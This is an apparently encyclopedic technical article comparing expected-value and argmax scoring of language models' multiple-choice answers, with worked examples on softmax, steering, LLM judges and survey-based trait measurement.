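# Expected-value and argmax scoring of multiple-choice answers from language models

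## How does a language model's answer become a trait score?

Expected-value scoring and argmax scoring are two ways of turning a language model's answer to a multiple-choice question into a number. A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word, a piece of a word or a single character). Researchers give these models questionnaires to measure tendencies such as how extraverted a model's self-description is, where its political answers lie, or how wordy it claims to be. Each question has a fixed list of permitted answers, and the model gives each one some probability. The argmax score is the numerical value of the most probable answer. The expected-value score is the average of all the answer values, weighted by their probabilities. The two scores are often close, but they can differ considerably, both on how strongly a model shows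 a trait and on whether training or a new prompt has changed it.

Both scores come from the same steps, which are easiest to follow for one item. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 240 statements about the habits of chatbots, including "I match the length of my response to the complexity of the question". The model rates this Likert item, a statement with an ordered scale of answers, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The item is meant to measure verbosity and is reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement indicates less of the trait.

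### From the prompt to the option distribution

The prompt contains the statement, the scale and an instruction, and it ends where the answer should begin. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues built their prompts from a short biography for the model to adopt, a phrase such as "Thinking about the statement", the statement itself, and a closing line that lists the permitted answers and their meanings.

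From this text the model computes a logit, a raw number that can be positive or negative, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total over the vocabulary:

P(token) = exp(logit of that token) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

*Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2024) points out that the token with the largest logit is also the most probable. Greedy decoding, which generates text by taking the most probable token at every step, will therefore output that token.

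Take some made-up logits for the five digits, and suppose that the exponentials of all other tokens add up to 5.

| Answer | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability over the whole vocabulary | Probability after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.054 | 0.060 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.148 | 0.164 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 12.18 | 0.243 | 0.270 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 20.09 | 0.401 | 0.445 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.054 | 0.060 |
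| all other tokens | | 5.00 | 0.100 | |

The probabilities of the five digits add up to 0.90, which is called the option mass. The other 0.10 goes to tokens that are not answers, such as a space or the first word of an explanation. Dividing each digit's probability by 0.90 gives the option distribution in the last column, which sums to one. Below, pₖ is the rescaled probability of answer k.

*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), a study of political bias, applies softmax to only the logits of the four permitted answer tokens. This gives the same result as applying softmax to the whole vocabulary and then rescaling the four probabilities to sum to 1, because the sum over the vocabulary cancels. Commercial interfaces usually return log-probabilities for a few top tokens rather than all the logits. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) requests the top 20,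 keeps those that are valid option letters, exponentiates their log-probabilities and rescales the results. An option missing from the top 20 gets a capped share of the leftover probability, and if no option appears, every option gets the same probability. On a five-point scale, equal probabilities would produce an expected value of exactly 3, so a missing answer would look like a neutral one.

Rescaling never changes which option has the highest probability, so it doesn't affect the argmax score, but it does affect the expected value. In the example, skipping the division and summing each digit times its raw probability gives 2.95 instead of the rescaled 3.28. The shortfall comes entirely from the missing tenth of the probability and has nothing to do with verbosity. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) distinguishes the raw and rescaled forms for answer letters and notes that both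 describe only the first token, which may not match the answer a model gives after writing out its reasoning.

### From the option distribution to the trait

The two definitions are short:

argmax score = the k for which pₖ is largest

expected-value score = Σ k · pₖ = 1·p₁ + 2·p₂ + 3·p₃ + 4·p₄ + 5·p₅

In the example, the argmax score is 4 and the expected-value score is 3.28. These are the mode and the mean of the option distribution. The margin is the gap in log-probability between the top option and a rival. It equals the difference between their logits, which is 3.0 − 2.5 = 0.5 for answers 4 and 3.

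A real item shows a smaller gap. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) reports answers a model gave on behalf of simulated Lithuanian employees. For one of them, a 22-year-old woman in a small service firm, and the statement "I can plan my work so that I finish it on time", the probabilities for levels 1 to 5 were 0.01, 0.15, 0.53, 0.30 and 0.01. The most probable level is 3 and the expected value is 3.15. The expected value is higher because the model gave level 4 twice the probability of level 2, a difference the argmax score does not reflect.

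The researcher then reverses the score of any reverse-keyed item. On a five-point scale, x becomes 6 − x, so the verbosity item now has an argmax score of 2 and an expected-value score of 2.72. Flipping the answer values before scoring gives the same result under both methods.

The trait score is the average of the trait's item scores. Suppose verbosity had only one other item, the forward-keyed "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for", with option distribution (0.05, 0.10, 0.25, 0.40, 0.20). Its argmax score is 4 and its expected value is 3.60. The trait score is then (2 + 4)/2 = 3.00 by argmax and (2.72 + 3.60)/2 = 3.16 by expected value.

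The trait scores are much closer than the item scores were, partly because of how the items happened to be keyed. When the most probable answer is off the centre of the scale, the other options usually shift the mean toward the middle. Here the model agreed with both statements, so reverse-scoring one of them reversed its shift, and the two shifts largely cancelled. If the model had disagreed with the first statement and agreed with the second, both answers would have indicated wordiness and the shifts would have added up. The gap between the scorers therefore tends to be widest for models whose answers all indicate the same end of the trait.

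### Scoring by repeated sampling

A researcher can also compute a sampled score, without using the probabilities, by giving the model the same item many times with random sampling on and averaging the answers. Each answer is k with probability pₖ, so the average converges to the expected value, Σ k · pₖ, as the number of draws grows. Discarding invalid replies has the same effect as rescaling. A wider distribution requires more draws for the same precision. In the verbosity example, the standard deviation is about 1.0, so the average of 30 draws will typically differ from the true mean by about 1.0/√30, or 0.18 of a scale point. Most of that noise averages out over a trait with dozens of items.

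The sampled score depends on the temperature, a number that divides the logits before softmax. Higher temperatures flatten the distribution. The made-up logits give an expected value of 3.28 before reversal at temperature 1 and 3.13 at temperature 2. As the temperature falls toward zero, all the probability gathers on answer 4 and the sampled score becomes the argmax score. Repeated sampling therefore estimates the expected value at the sampling temperature, and a comparison with log-probabilities is fair only if they are for the same temperature.

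Contreras put each item to 25 models 30 times at temperature 1. For the seven models that exposed log-probabilities, he also computed the expected value directly. The sampled and computed values had an average correlation of 0.999. A correlation would not reveal a constant offset, but there is no mathematical reason to expect one if the sampled answers and the log-probabilities come from the same prompt.

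### Items whose options have no order

On a two-option item that measures a trait, the natural values are 1 for the option that indicates the trait (the keyed option) and 0 for the other. The argmax score is then 1 if the keyed option has more than half of the probability and 0 if it has less. The expected value is the probability of the keyed option. If the keyed option has a probability of 0.6 on all ten items of a test, the trait score is 1.0 by argmax and 0.6 by expected value. If the probability is 0.45 on all ten, the scores are 0 and 0.45.

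The mean is not meaningful when a question has three or more unordered options. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) discusses a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with the options "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". We could number these 1 to 4 and compute a mean, but it would change if we listed them in a different order, whereas the most probable option doesn't depend on the numbering.

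A mean can be calculated once someone assigns values to the options. If the correct answer is worth 1 and the others 0, the expected value is the probability of the correct answer. Contreras wrote 60 scenario items with four possible responses each, scored from 1 to 4 by how much of the trait the response shows, and shuffled the responses on every run so that the score depends on a response's content rather than its position. *Navigating the digital spectrum* computes an expected position and a variance for the 62 agree-or-disagree propositions of the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz. In its other tasks, the candidates are unordered labels, so it uses the probabilities only to choose a predicted class.

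Researchers also assign the numeric values of Likert answers. Coding the answers 1 to 5 assumes that the step from "disagree" to "neutral" is as large as the step from "agree" to "strongly agree". The expected-value score relies on this assumption within every item. Argmax scoring doesn't need values to choose the winning option, but it relies on the same assumption once the researcher averages items into a trait score.

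### Where the two scorers came from

Argmax scoring entered the field through knowledge tests. One of the best known is MMLU, a set of 14,042 four-option questions across 57 subjects. *Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast* (2024) describes the usual procedure, which is to measure the probability of "A", "B", "C" and "D" after the question and take the most probable letter as the model's answer. Holtzman and colleagues already treated this rule as one of the two standard methods in 2021. The other averages the log-probability over the tokens of a written-out answer, so that long answers are not penalized for their length. Taking the most probable option is an obvious choice when a question has one right answer, but it needs more justification for personality items, which have none.

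Probability-weighted ratings became known through work on automatic grading. In *G-EVAL*, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate summaries and dialogue replies on scales such as 1 to 5 for coherence. They noticed that one digit, often 3, dominated the ratings, and that the models gave whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals. As a result, many texts of different quality received the same score. To separate them, they multiplied each possible rating by its probability and added up the products. GPT-4 did not expose token probabilities then, so they estimated them from 20 samples at temperature 1. Their GPT-4 scores are therefore sampled scores, as defined above.

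*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) has GPT-4o rate how well replies accord with human values on a scale from 0 to 100, and uses this formula to calculate the score. If GPT-4o puts 60% probability on "30" and 40% on "40", the score is 34, whereas argmax would give 30. The paper credits the weighting to a 2025 protocol by Turner and colleagues, but *G-EVAL*, which Liu and colleagues first posted in March 2023, uses the same sum.

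A second misattribution matters more for trait measurement because it concerns the most prominent personality study. Serapio-García and colleagues gave 18 models a 300-item and a 44-item inventory of the Big Five traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness). Their work began as a 2023 preprint and appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. The preprint describes argmax scoring, but Contreras presents his expected-value formula as following their framework. For Google's PaLM models, Serapio-García and colleagues ranked the log-probabilities of the answer options to simulate the model's chosen response. For the other models, they restricted the output to the permitted answers and had the model generate the most likely one. In both cases, they then applied the ordinary reversal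 and averaging.

The slip doesn't affect Contreras's own numbers, but the Big Five results come from argmax scoring, so they aren't evidence about expected-value scores. A kind of averaging in the study may have contributed to the confusion. The team repeated the inventories under 1,250 combinations of biography, instruction and answer wording, and the argmax answer can change from one combination to the next. Averaging over the combinations would give a graded number, but it would reflect how often each option was the most probable answer, so an option that was a close second every time would contribute nothing.

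By 2024 there was direct evidence that the choice of method can alter results. Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust*, took questions about irony, metaphor, deceit and four other kinds of non-literal or context-dependent language and derived answers from four models in five ways:

- letting the model write freely and classifying the reply by hand
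- comparing the probabilities of the full answer texts
- comparing the probabilities of the answer labels
- having the model rate each answer on a five-point scale and taking the probability-weighted mean rating
- comparing numerical representations (embeddings) of the prompt and each answer

Accuracy depended on the method, and the best method differed between models and kinds of question. For text-davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, free writing, full texts and labels were each the most accurate on some kinds of question. Labels did best for three of the four models. The weighted ratings took extra work but brought no visible gain in accuracy, even though Tsvilodub and colleagues reported only the best-performing wording of the rating scale for each model.

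This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using the mean instead of the mode, because the rating method also used a different prompt from the label method and still chose the answer with the highest weighted mean, which is an argmax over expected values. The models are also old, and the choice of method seemed to matter less for the better ones. Still, accuracy changed while the items and models stayed the same, which is why Tsvilodub and colleagues count the scoring method among the "researcher degrees of freedom", the choices that can lead researchers to different results from the same material.

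## Why can the most probable answer stay the same while the distribution moves?

The argmax score depends only on which option is most probable. Training, a new prompt or a change to the model's internals can shift a good deal of probability between options, but the argmax score stays the same until a different option becomes the most probable. The expected-value score responds to any change that shifts the mean, however small. How long the argmax score stays the same, and how far it then jumps, depend on the item's starting probabilities.

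### A steady push on one item

Suppose something pushes the model toward the higher options of a five-point item. It adds t to the logit of option 1, 2t to the logit of option 2, and so on up to 5t for option 5, where t is the strength of the push. If pₖ is the starting probability of option k, the softmax function gives the new probability:

pₖ(t) = pₖ · exp(tk) / Σᵢ pᵢ · exp(ti)

Differentiating with respect to t shows how fast each probability changes. Writing m for the current expected value:

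rate of change of pₖ(t) = pₖ(t) · (k − m)

Options above the mean gain probability and options below it lose some. Multiplying by k and summing over the options gives the rate for the expected value itself:

rate of change of m = Σ k · pₖ(t) · (k − m) = Σ k² · pₖ(t) − m²

The right-hand side is the variance of the option distribution, so an upward push always raises the expected value unless one option has all the probability. The more spread out the probability is, the faster the expected value rises.

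For the argmax score, compare the leading option k with a higher option j. The denominators cancel:

pⱼ(t) / pₖ(t) = (pⱼ / pₖ) · exp(t(j − k))

Option j overtakes option k when this ratio exceeds 1, which happens when

t(j − k) > ln(pₖ / pⱼ)

The right-hand side is the starting margin between the two options. This margin shrinks at a rate of t for a rival one step above the leader, and twice as fast for a rival two steps above.

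Take an item with the starting distribution (0.02, 0.08, 0.60, 0.20, 0.10). Its argmax score is 3 and its expected value is 3.28.

| Push t | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Argmax score | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 3 | 3.28 |
| 0.25 | 0.547 | 0.234 | 0.150 | 3 | 3.46 |
| 0.50 | 0.477 | 0.262 | 0.216 | 3 | 3.64 |
| 0.75 | 0.396 | 0.280 | 0.296 | 3 | 3.84 |
| 0.90 | 0.346 | 0.284 | 0.349 | 5 | 3.96 |
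| 1.00 | 0.313 | 0.284 | 0.386 | 5 | 4.04 |

The initial variance is 0.68, so the expected value starts rising at 0.68 scale points per unit of t and continues at roughly that rate throughout. The argmax score stays at 3 until t = ½ ln 6 ≈ 0.896, where options 3 and 5 tie and the expected value is about 3.96, and then jumps straight to 5. Argmax therefore understates the change up to the threshold and overstates it just beyond. A push of 0.75 leaves the argmax score unchanged but raises the expected value by 0.56. A push of 0.90 raises the argmax score by 2 and the expected value by 0.68.

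Option 4 is never the most probable, even though it starts with twice the probability of option 5. It overtakes option 3 only when t > ln 3 ≈ 1.10, but option 5 overtakes option 4 at t = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. In general, a middle option can become the most probable only if its starting probability exceeds the geometric mean of its neighbours' probabilities, here √(0.60 × 0.10) ≈ 0.245. If option 4 had started at 0.25 and option 3 at 0.55, the argmax score would have gone from 3 to 4 to 5.

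Under a downward push, the argmax score stays at 3 until t = −½ ln 30 ≈ −1.70, where option 1 ties with option 3 and the expected value is about 2.05. An argmax score of 3 on this item can therefore occur with any expected value from about 2.05 to 3.96, a range almost half the length of the scale.

### How closely real interventions resemble the push

The exponential formula is a simplification, but it is close to the standard theory of activation steering. Steering means adding a fixed vector to a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text, to bring out some trait or concept. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) derives that the log-odds between two concepts change linearly with the size of the added vector, assuming that models represent concepts as directions in the space of activations. The push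 above also changes log-odds linearly.

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) analysed a simplified model in which the steered activations feed directly into the logits. They proved that as steering strength grows, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls. Only the tokens most strongly associated with the target concept keep gaining probability. They found support for their predictions in eleven language models. Option 4 follows this pattern in the example. Its probability peaks at 0.284, just as the expected value passes 4, and then declines without ever having been the largest.

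Real models have more layers between the steered activations and the logits, so the logits of "1" to "5" may not rise in equal steps. If steering raises the logit of option k by t·sₖ, the expected value changes with t at a rate equal to the covariance between k and sₖ under the current answer probabilities, whatever the values of sₖ. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) gives the general formula, and *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) uses the equivalent statement for the probabilities.

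When the covariance is zero, the expected value can stay the same while the most probable answer changes. For example, adding 1.5 to the logits of options 1 and 5 changes the distribution (0.15, 0.10, 0.50, 0.10, 0.15) to about (0.33, 0.05, 0.24, 0.05, 0.33). The expected value stays at 3, but the most probable answer moves from the middle option to a tie between the two extremes. The expected value measures movement along the scale, so it misses a model becoming more polarized in both directions at once. Conversely, flattening an off-centre distribution moves the expected value without changing the most probable answer.

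### Averaging over many items

Averaging over several items makes the jumps smaller, but the argmax trait score still moves only when the most probable answer to an individual item changes, so its sensitivity depends on how many items are near a tie.

Imagine four tests with ten items each, on which the model divides its probability between options 3 and 4 only and option 3 always leads. The tests differ in their margins. A push of t = 0.55 has these effects:

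| Margins of the ten items | Argmax trait score | Expected-value trait score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, … 1.0 | 3.0 → 3.5 | 3.37 → 3.50 |
| all 0.5 | 3.0 → 4.0 | 3.38 → 3.51 |
| all 2.0 | 3.0 → 3.0 | 3.12 → 3.19 |
| all 8.0 | 3.0 → 3.0 | 3.0003 → 3.0006 |

The expected value rises by 0.13 on both of the first two tests. The argmax trait score rises by half a point on one, where the push moves five items over the threshold, and by a full point on the other, where it moves all ten. With margins of 2.0, the argmax score doesn't change. Two studies that apply equally strong interventions could therefore report very different argmax effects just because their questionnaires have different margins.

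When the margins are all 8.0, neither score is much use. Option 3 has more than 99.9% of the probability, the variance is close to zero, and the expected value moves by about 0.0002. The push still shrinks every margin from 8.0 to 7.45, which a researcher could see by recording log-probabilities, but any score built from the probabilities themselves barely changes. Switching from argmax to expected value therefore helps mainly when a model is undecided between options.

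The two scorers give the same total movement on a long test whose items are spread evenly from strongly favouring option 3 to strongly favouring option 4. When the probabilities shift towards option 4, the few items that cross the threshold each add a whole point to the argmax total. The items near the boundary each add a fraction of a point to the expected-value total, and these fractions sum to the same amount.

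Work on model compression suggests that something similar happens with large numbers of ordinary next-token predictions. Compression makes a model cheaper to run, for instance by storing its parameters with fewer bits, and it disturbs the logits slightly. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 open models with the originals. For small disturbances, she derives this approximation:

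share of changed top tokens ≈ (density of margins at zero) × (average change in margin) / 2

The density of margins at zero is the share of predictions arbitrarily close to a tie, per unit of margin. The division by 2 accounts for compression shrinking margins about as often as it widens them, whereas a push toward one end of a scale has a consistent direction. Felicio also measured total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. The share of predictions whose top token changed was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05.

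Argmax can track the size of a distributional change quite well, given enough decisions with well-spread margins. But a personality scale may have only ten items for a trait, so its argmax trait score can move only in steps of 0.1. If the margins bunch together, the score may not move at all or may move several steps at once. Felicio's predictions were tokens in running text, and her ratio doesn't show how the margins of a particular questionnaire are distributed.

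Multiple-choice tests provide more direct evidence that close items are the ones that change. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) found that the gap between the two most probable letters under the original order of the answer options predicted well whether the answer would change under other orders, with a median AUC of 0.82. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen item whose answer changed had a smaller gap than one whose answer didn't, so guessing would give 0.5.) Among items the model got wrong under every order, the gap still separated those with a changing wrong answer from those with a constant one, so the result isn't fully explained by the tendency of easy items to have both large gaps and stable answers. The gap predicted changes less well for items the model had answered wrongly under the original order, with an AUC of 0.63.

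In *Consider, Then Choose* (2026), shuffling the options changed more than a third of answers when the model's certainty was below 0.8, about 17% when it was between 0.9 and 0.999, and 7% when it was 0.999 or higher. Near-certainty makes a change of answer much rarer but doesn't rule it out, because reordering the options can have a far larger effect than the small shifts considered so far.

### Different distributions with the same score

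The argmax score can stay the same while the distribution moves because it records only which answer is most probable. This loss of information matters even when nothing is pushing the model toward another answer. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes it in language models that grade other models' responses. In one of the paper's examples, a judge model rates a travel blog post from 1 to 5 and puts a probability of 0.62 on a rating of 3 and 0.38 on a rating of 4. The argmax score is 3. A post with a probability of 0.99 on 3 would get the same score, although the judge model came much closer to giving the first post a 4. The expected value is about 3.38 for the first post and, if the remaining 0.01 is on 4, 3.01 for the second.

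Their proof generalizes the example to any distribution with probability 1 − ε on one rating and ε on another, where ε is below 0.5. Changing ε within that range changes the expected value but not the argmax score. The expected value can therefore separate distributions that the argmax score cannot, but it doesn't separate every pair. For example, a distribution with everything on 3 has the same expected value as one split evenly between 1 and 5. No single number could distinguish all possible distributions over five options.

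Wang and colleagues then tested whether the lost information matters by having judge models rate responses individually and compare them in pairs. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, the conflict ratio, which is the share of pairs in which the ratings and the comparison disagree, was 23.32% for ordinary ratings and 14.89% for the complete TrustJudge method.

That method makes two changes at once. It uses expected values, and it replaces the 5-point scale with a 100-point scale. An ablation reports results for the components, and it fits the main results best if each row adds one change on its own:

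| Judge model | Single rating, 5 points | Expected value, 5 points | 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.73% | 26.10% | 24.54% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.32% | 17.08% | 17.94% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 24.35% | 24.03% | 22.10% |
| GPT-4o | 27.95% | 25.50% | 24.01% |

Scoring by expected value reduced conflicts for all four judges, by 0.3 to 6.2 percentage points. For three of them, the finer scale reduced conflicts more.

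The reduction may also overstate the benefit. If two responses get the same rating but the judge prefers one in the direct comparison, the pair counts as a conflict. Whole-number ratings produce many ties and expected values produce few, so breaking ties at random would by itself have removed some of these conflicts. The paper also reports a judging temperature of 1, so the single ratings were probably random draws rather than argmax scores. If so, part of the gain comes from removing sampling noise that argmax scores wouldn't have had.

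The improvement was also uneven. In a further test with three smaller judges and eight kinds of task, the average conflict ratio fell only from 23.32% to 20.63%, and for Qwen2.5-7B judging writing tasks it rose from 20.95% to 30.00%. The theorem is sound, but the extra information in the distribution is useful only if the judge's second choices are related to quality.

### Steps and near ties in steering experiments

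If an answer changes only when a push exceeds a margin, gradually increasing the push should produce steps at irregular intervals. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, saw this pattern with a personality trait. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, then used linear regression to find directions in the model's activations that track the trait scores. They steered the model by adding a multiple of one of these directions to its activations.

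For extraversion, they showed the model ten statements and asked it to pick the five that fit it best. Five statements were extraverted, such as "I am the life of the party", and five were introverted, such as "I don't talk a lot". They varied the steering strength only from −0.4 to 0.4, because stronger steering made the model produce gibberish. With their most reliable steering vector, the share of extraverted choices rose consistently with steering strength, but in steps that occurred at unevenly spaced strengths.

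Unequal margins would explain the unequal spacing, because each statement would enter or leave the selection when the push was large enough to overcome its margin. But the steering strength may also affect the logits unevenly, and the two explanations are hard to separate because Frising and Balcells reported the model's choices, not their probabilities. The task also differs from a Likert questionnaire because each chosen statement takes one of five places.

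The same limitation affects their most striking negative result. When they added a description of an extraverted character to the prompt, steering had no observable effect on the choices at any strength. They conclude that explicit descriptions override steering. That may be right, but the description could also have caused pinning, by widening the margins so much that steering moved the probabilities without changing any choice. Recording the option distributions would show which happened.

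In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) recorded the distributions for a task with no right answer and no trait involved. They asked Qwen3-4B for a number between 1 and 30 and increased the activation of a single neuron just before the model answered. This edit changed the probabilities in a similar way across 18 differently worded prompts, so they tried to estimate each prompt's new distribution from the other 17. They took the median change in each number's log-probability across those 17 prompts and applied it to the remaining prompt's starting distribution.

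Compared with assuming that nothing had changed, the estimates reduced the error by 89.0% over all 18 prompts. Error here means the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. On one prompt, "Pick one integer in the inclusive interval [1, 30]", the estimate reduced the error by 88.9% but still kept 17 as the most probable number, when the edited model's most probable number was 15.

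| | P(17) | P(15) | Most probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 0.596 | 0.404 | 17 |
| After the edit | 0.492 | 0.507 | 15 |

The log-probability gap between 17 and 15 started at 0.39. The edit reduced it by about 0.42, but the estimate predicted a reduction of only 0.28, which would have left 17 slightly ahead. This error of 0.14 is small for a distribution, but it was enough to make the predicted argmax wrong. As Huang and Liu increased the strength of the edit, the two probabilities converged smoothly, while the written answer remained 17 up to 0.875 of full strength and was 15 at full strength. If we treat the numbers as scores, the expected value fell by only about 0.2, from 16.2 to 16.0, while the argmax score fell by 2.

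Huang and Liu chose this unusual prompt because it was the only case in which any of their edits had changed the most probable number. Its starting margin was 0.39, while the median across the 18 prompts was 19.8. A margin of 19.8 means that one number is several hundred million times as probable as the other, and the edit shifted these margins by an average of about 0.28. For most of the prompts, the edit was therefore too small to change the argmax, and the expected value would barely have moved either, as in the last row of the ten-item table. The experiment shows that an accurate account of how a distribution moved can still miss a change in the most probable answer, but it can't show how often this happens.

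It also shows why a margin against one rival can't replace the whole distribution. The edit lowered the probability of 17, and 15 gained most of what 17 lost. But the log-odds of 17 against 23 rose by 0.40, because the probability of 23, already tiny, fell proportionally further. On its own, that rise would suggest that 17 had become more probable.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had already debated whether sudden changes come from the model or from the score when they studied emergent abilities. These abilities are absent in smaller language models and seemed to appear suddenly in larger ones. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the suddenness came from the choice of metric. Accuracy on a multiple-choice question is discontinuous because each answer counts as either right or wrong. A model's probability for the right option could rise steadily for a long time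 before its accuracy improved, just as the expected value in the worked example rises while the argmax score stays at 3.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters and compared them by pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text. On MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese collection of exam questions, accuracy rose above the level of guessing only after the loss fell to about 2.2. The threshold stayed the same when they scored the models by the probability of the correct answer, which is the expected value for a question with one right answer.

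The probabilities of the correct answers were also flat before the threshold. A third measure, the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, improved somewhat before the threshold. Du and colleagues point out that a better Brier score doesn't always mean better performance on the task.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained many small models from different random starting points on tasks such as adding long numbers. At certain sizes, the results formed two clusters, one of successes and one of failures. As model size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success, while the average over all the runs rose more smoothly because the share of successful runs grew gradually. The mode and mean here are taken across models rather than across the answer options of one item, but in both cases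 the mode can stay the same while the mean changes.

The two clusters were real differences between models. They persisted when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with continuous measures of loss, including on MMLU for 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B whose final layers they had reset and trained further. So a sudden change in an argmax score can come from an abrupt change in the distribution or from a smooth one that passes a point where two options are equally probable. Comparing the option probabilities before and after the change can distinguish the two cases.

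## When has the choice of scorer changed a trait measured in a model?

In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) applied several scorers to the same 32,000 answers, which is the most direct way to find out whether the choice of scorer matters. Eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters each held 100 ten-turn conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which played the user. After every reply, the researchers asked the model to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused and impulsive it was. They put each question to a separate copy of the conversation, so no rating could influence a later one.

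Each answer was scored in three ways, using the greedy digit (the mode), a single digit sampled at temperature 0.8, and the expected digit (the mean). In a conversation about moving to a new city, for example, LLaMA 3.1 8B rated its happiness as 5, while the expected digit was 5.29. The ten digits together had 99.9% of the probability on average, so rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1 made little difference.

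The greedy digits varied less than the expected digits. Martorell and Bianchi measured the variation with entropy, which is 0 bits if every answer gets the same score, 1 bit if the scores split evenly between two values, and 3.32 bits if they spread evenly over ten bins. The greedy digits had 0.53 to 1.06 bits, depending on the state being measured, while the expected digits, sorted into the same ten bins, had 0.85 to 1.54 bits.

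A wider spread is useful only if it carries information. Martorell and Bianchi tested this with linear probes, which are directions in a model's activations that separate two opposite states. For instance, they found the wellbeing direction by contrasting replies the model wrote when told to be happy with replies it wrote when told to be sad. They then correlated each reading with the probe score from just before the model gave its rating.

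| State | Entropy, sampled | Entropy, expected | Correlation with probe, greedy | Correlation, sampled | Correlation, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 1.35 | 1.43 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Interest | 1.17 | 1.18 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Focus | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Impulsivity | 1.69 | 1.54 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The expected digit correlated best with the probe for all four states, although its lead on impulsivity was negligible. The sampled digits varied about as much as the expected ones, but for wellbeing and interest they correlated less well with the probe than the greedy digits did, so much of their variation was noise from drawing a single answer.

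### Why the higher correlation doesn't validate the ratings

These correlations suggest that the expected digit keeps more of the information available when the model answers, but they don't show that it measures the model's wellbeing. The probe reads activations that go on to produce the digit probabilities, and Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that it may partly pick up the rating the model is about to give instead of the state. A score that uses all the digit probabilities would then tend to match the probe better than one that uses only the largest, even if the probe didn't measure wellbeing.

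A more serious problem is that the question changes what the probe measures. Someone who asks how happy a model is is presumably asking about its state during the conversation, so Martorell and Bianchi also averaged the probe score over the reply before the question. An increase of one standard deviation in this earlier score was associated with an increase of only 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations in the expected digit, compared with 0.09 to 0.33 for the score after the question.

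To check that this difference didn't come from comparing a whole reply with a single token, they measured the probe score at the same position in the original conversation, where the user's real next message appeared instead of the rating question. This score's association with the rating was again close to zero. The rating question shifted the probe score from this baseline by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and a question about the length of the previous reply shifted it by the same amount.

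The ratings also weren't specific to the state being rated. Of the four probes, the expected digit was most strongly associated with its own in only 9 of the 32 combinations of model and state. For example, the happiness ratings of LLaMA 3.1 8B had an association of 0.77 with the interest probe and 0.10 with the wellbeing probe. A model's ratings of itself were also related almost as closely to its ratings of the user as to its ratings of "the assistant".

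The comparison of the three readings used only the matching probe for each question, so it can't rule out that the expected digit also tracks the non-matching probes more closely than the greedy digit does. If so, the expected digit would be a more precise reading of an answer that still isn't specifically about happiness.

Martorell and Bianchi drew their main conclusions from expected digits alone, so they didn't show that any conclusion depends on the scorer, though some might. From the first turn to the tenth, the expected ratings rose by an average of 0.30 to 0.86 points, while the probe scores for wellbeing, interest and focus fell. Greedy digits could miss or exaggerate a drift of less than one point, depending on how many answers start near a tie between two digits. The comparison of readings covers spread and correlation, but not this drift or the average rating.

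### A changed conclusion in the World Values Survey

Greedy and sampled answers have led to different conclusions about how closely models match human values. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, put 143 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values, to four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. He compared greedy decoding with repeated sampling, and asked for answers both as bare numbers and after written reasoning. To measure a model's distance from a country, he put all answers on a scale from 0 to 1, squared the difference from the national average and averaged over the questions. These are the distances from respondents in the United States:

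| Model | Bare number, greedy | Bare number, sampled | After reasoning, greedy | After reasoning, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.094 | 0.041 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.165 | 0.059 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
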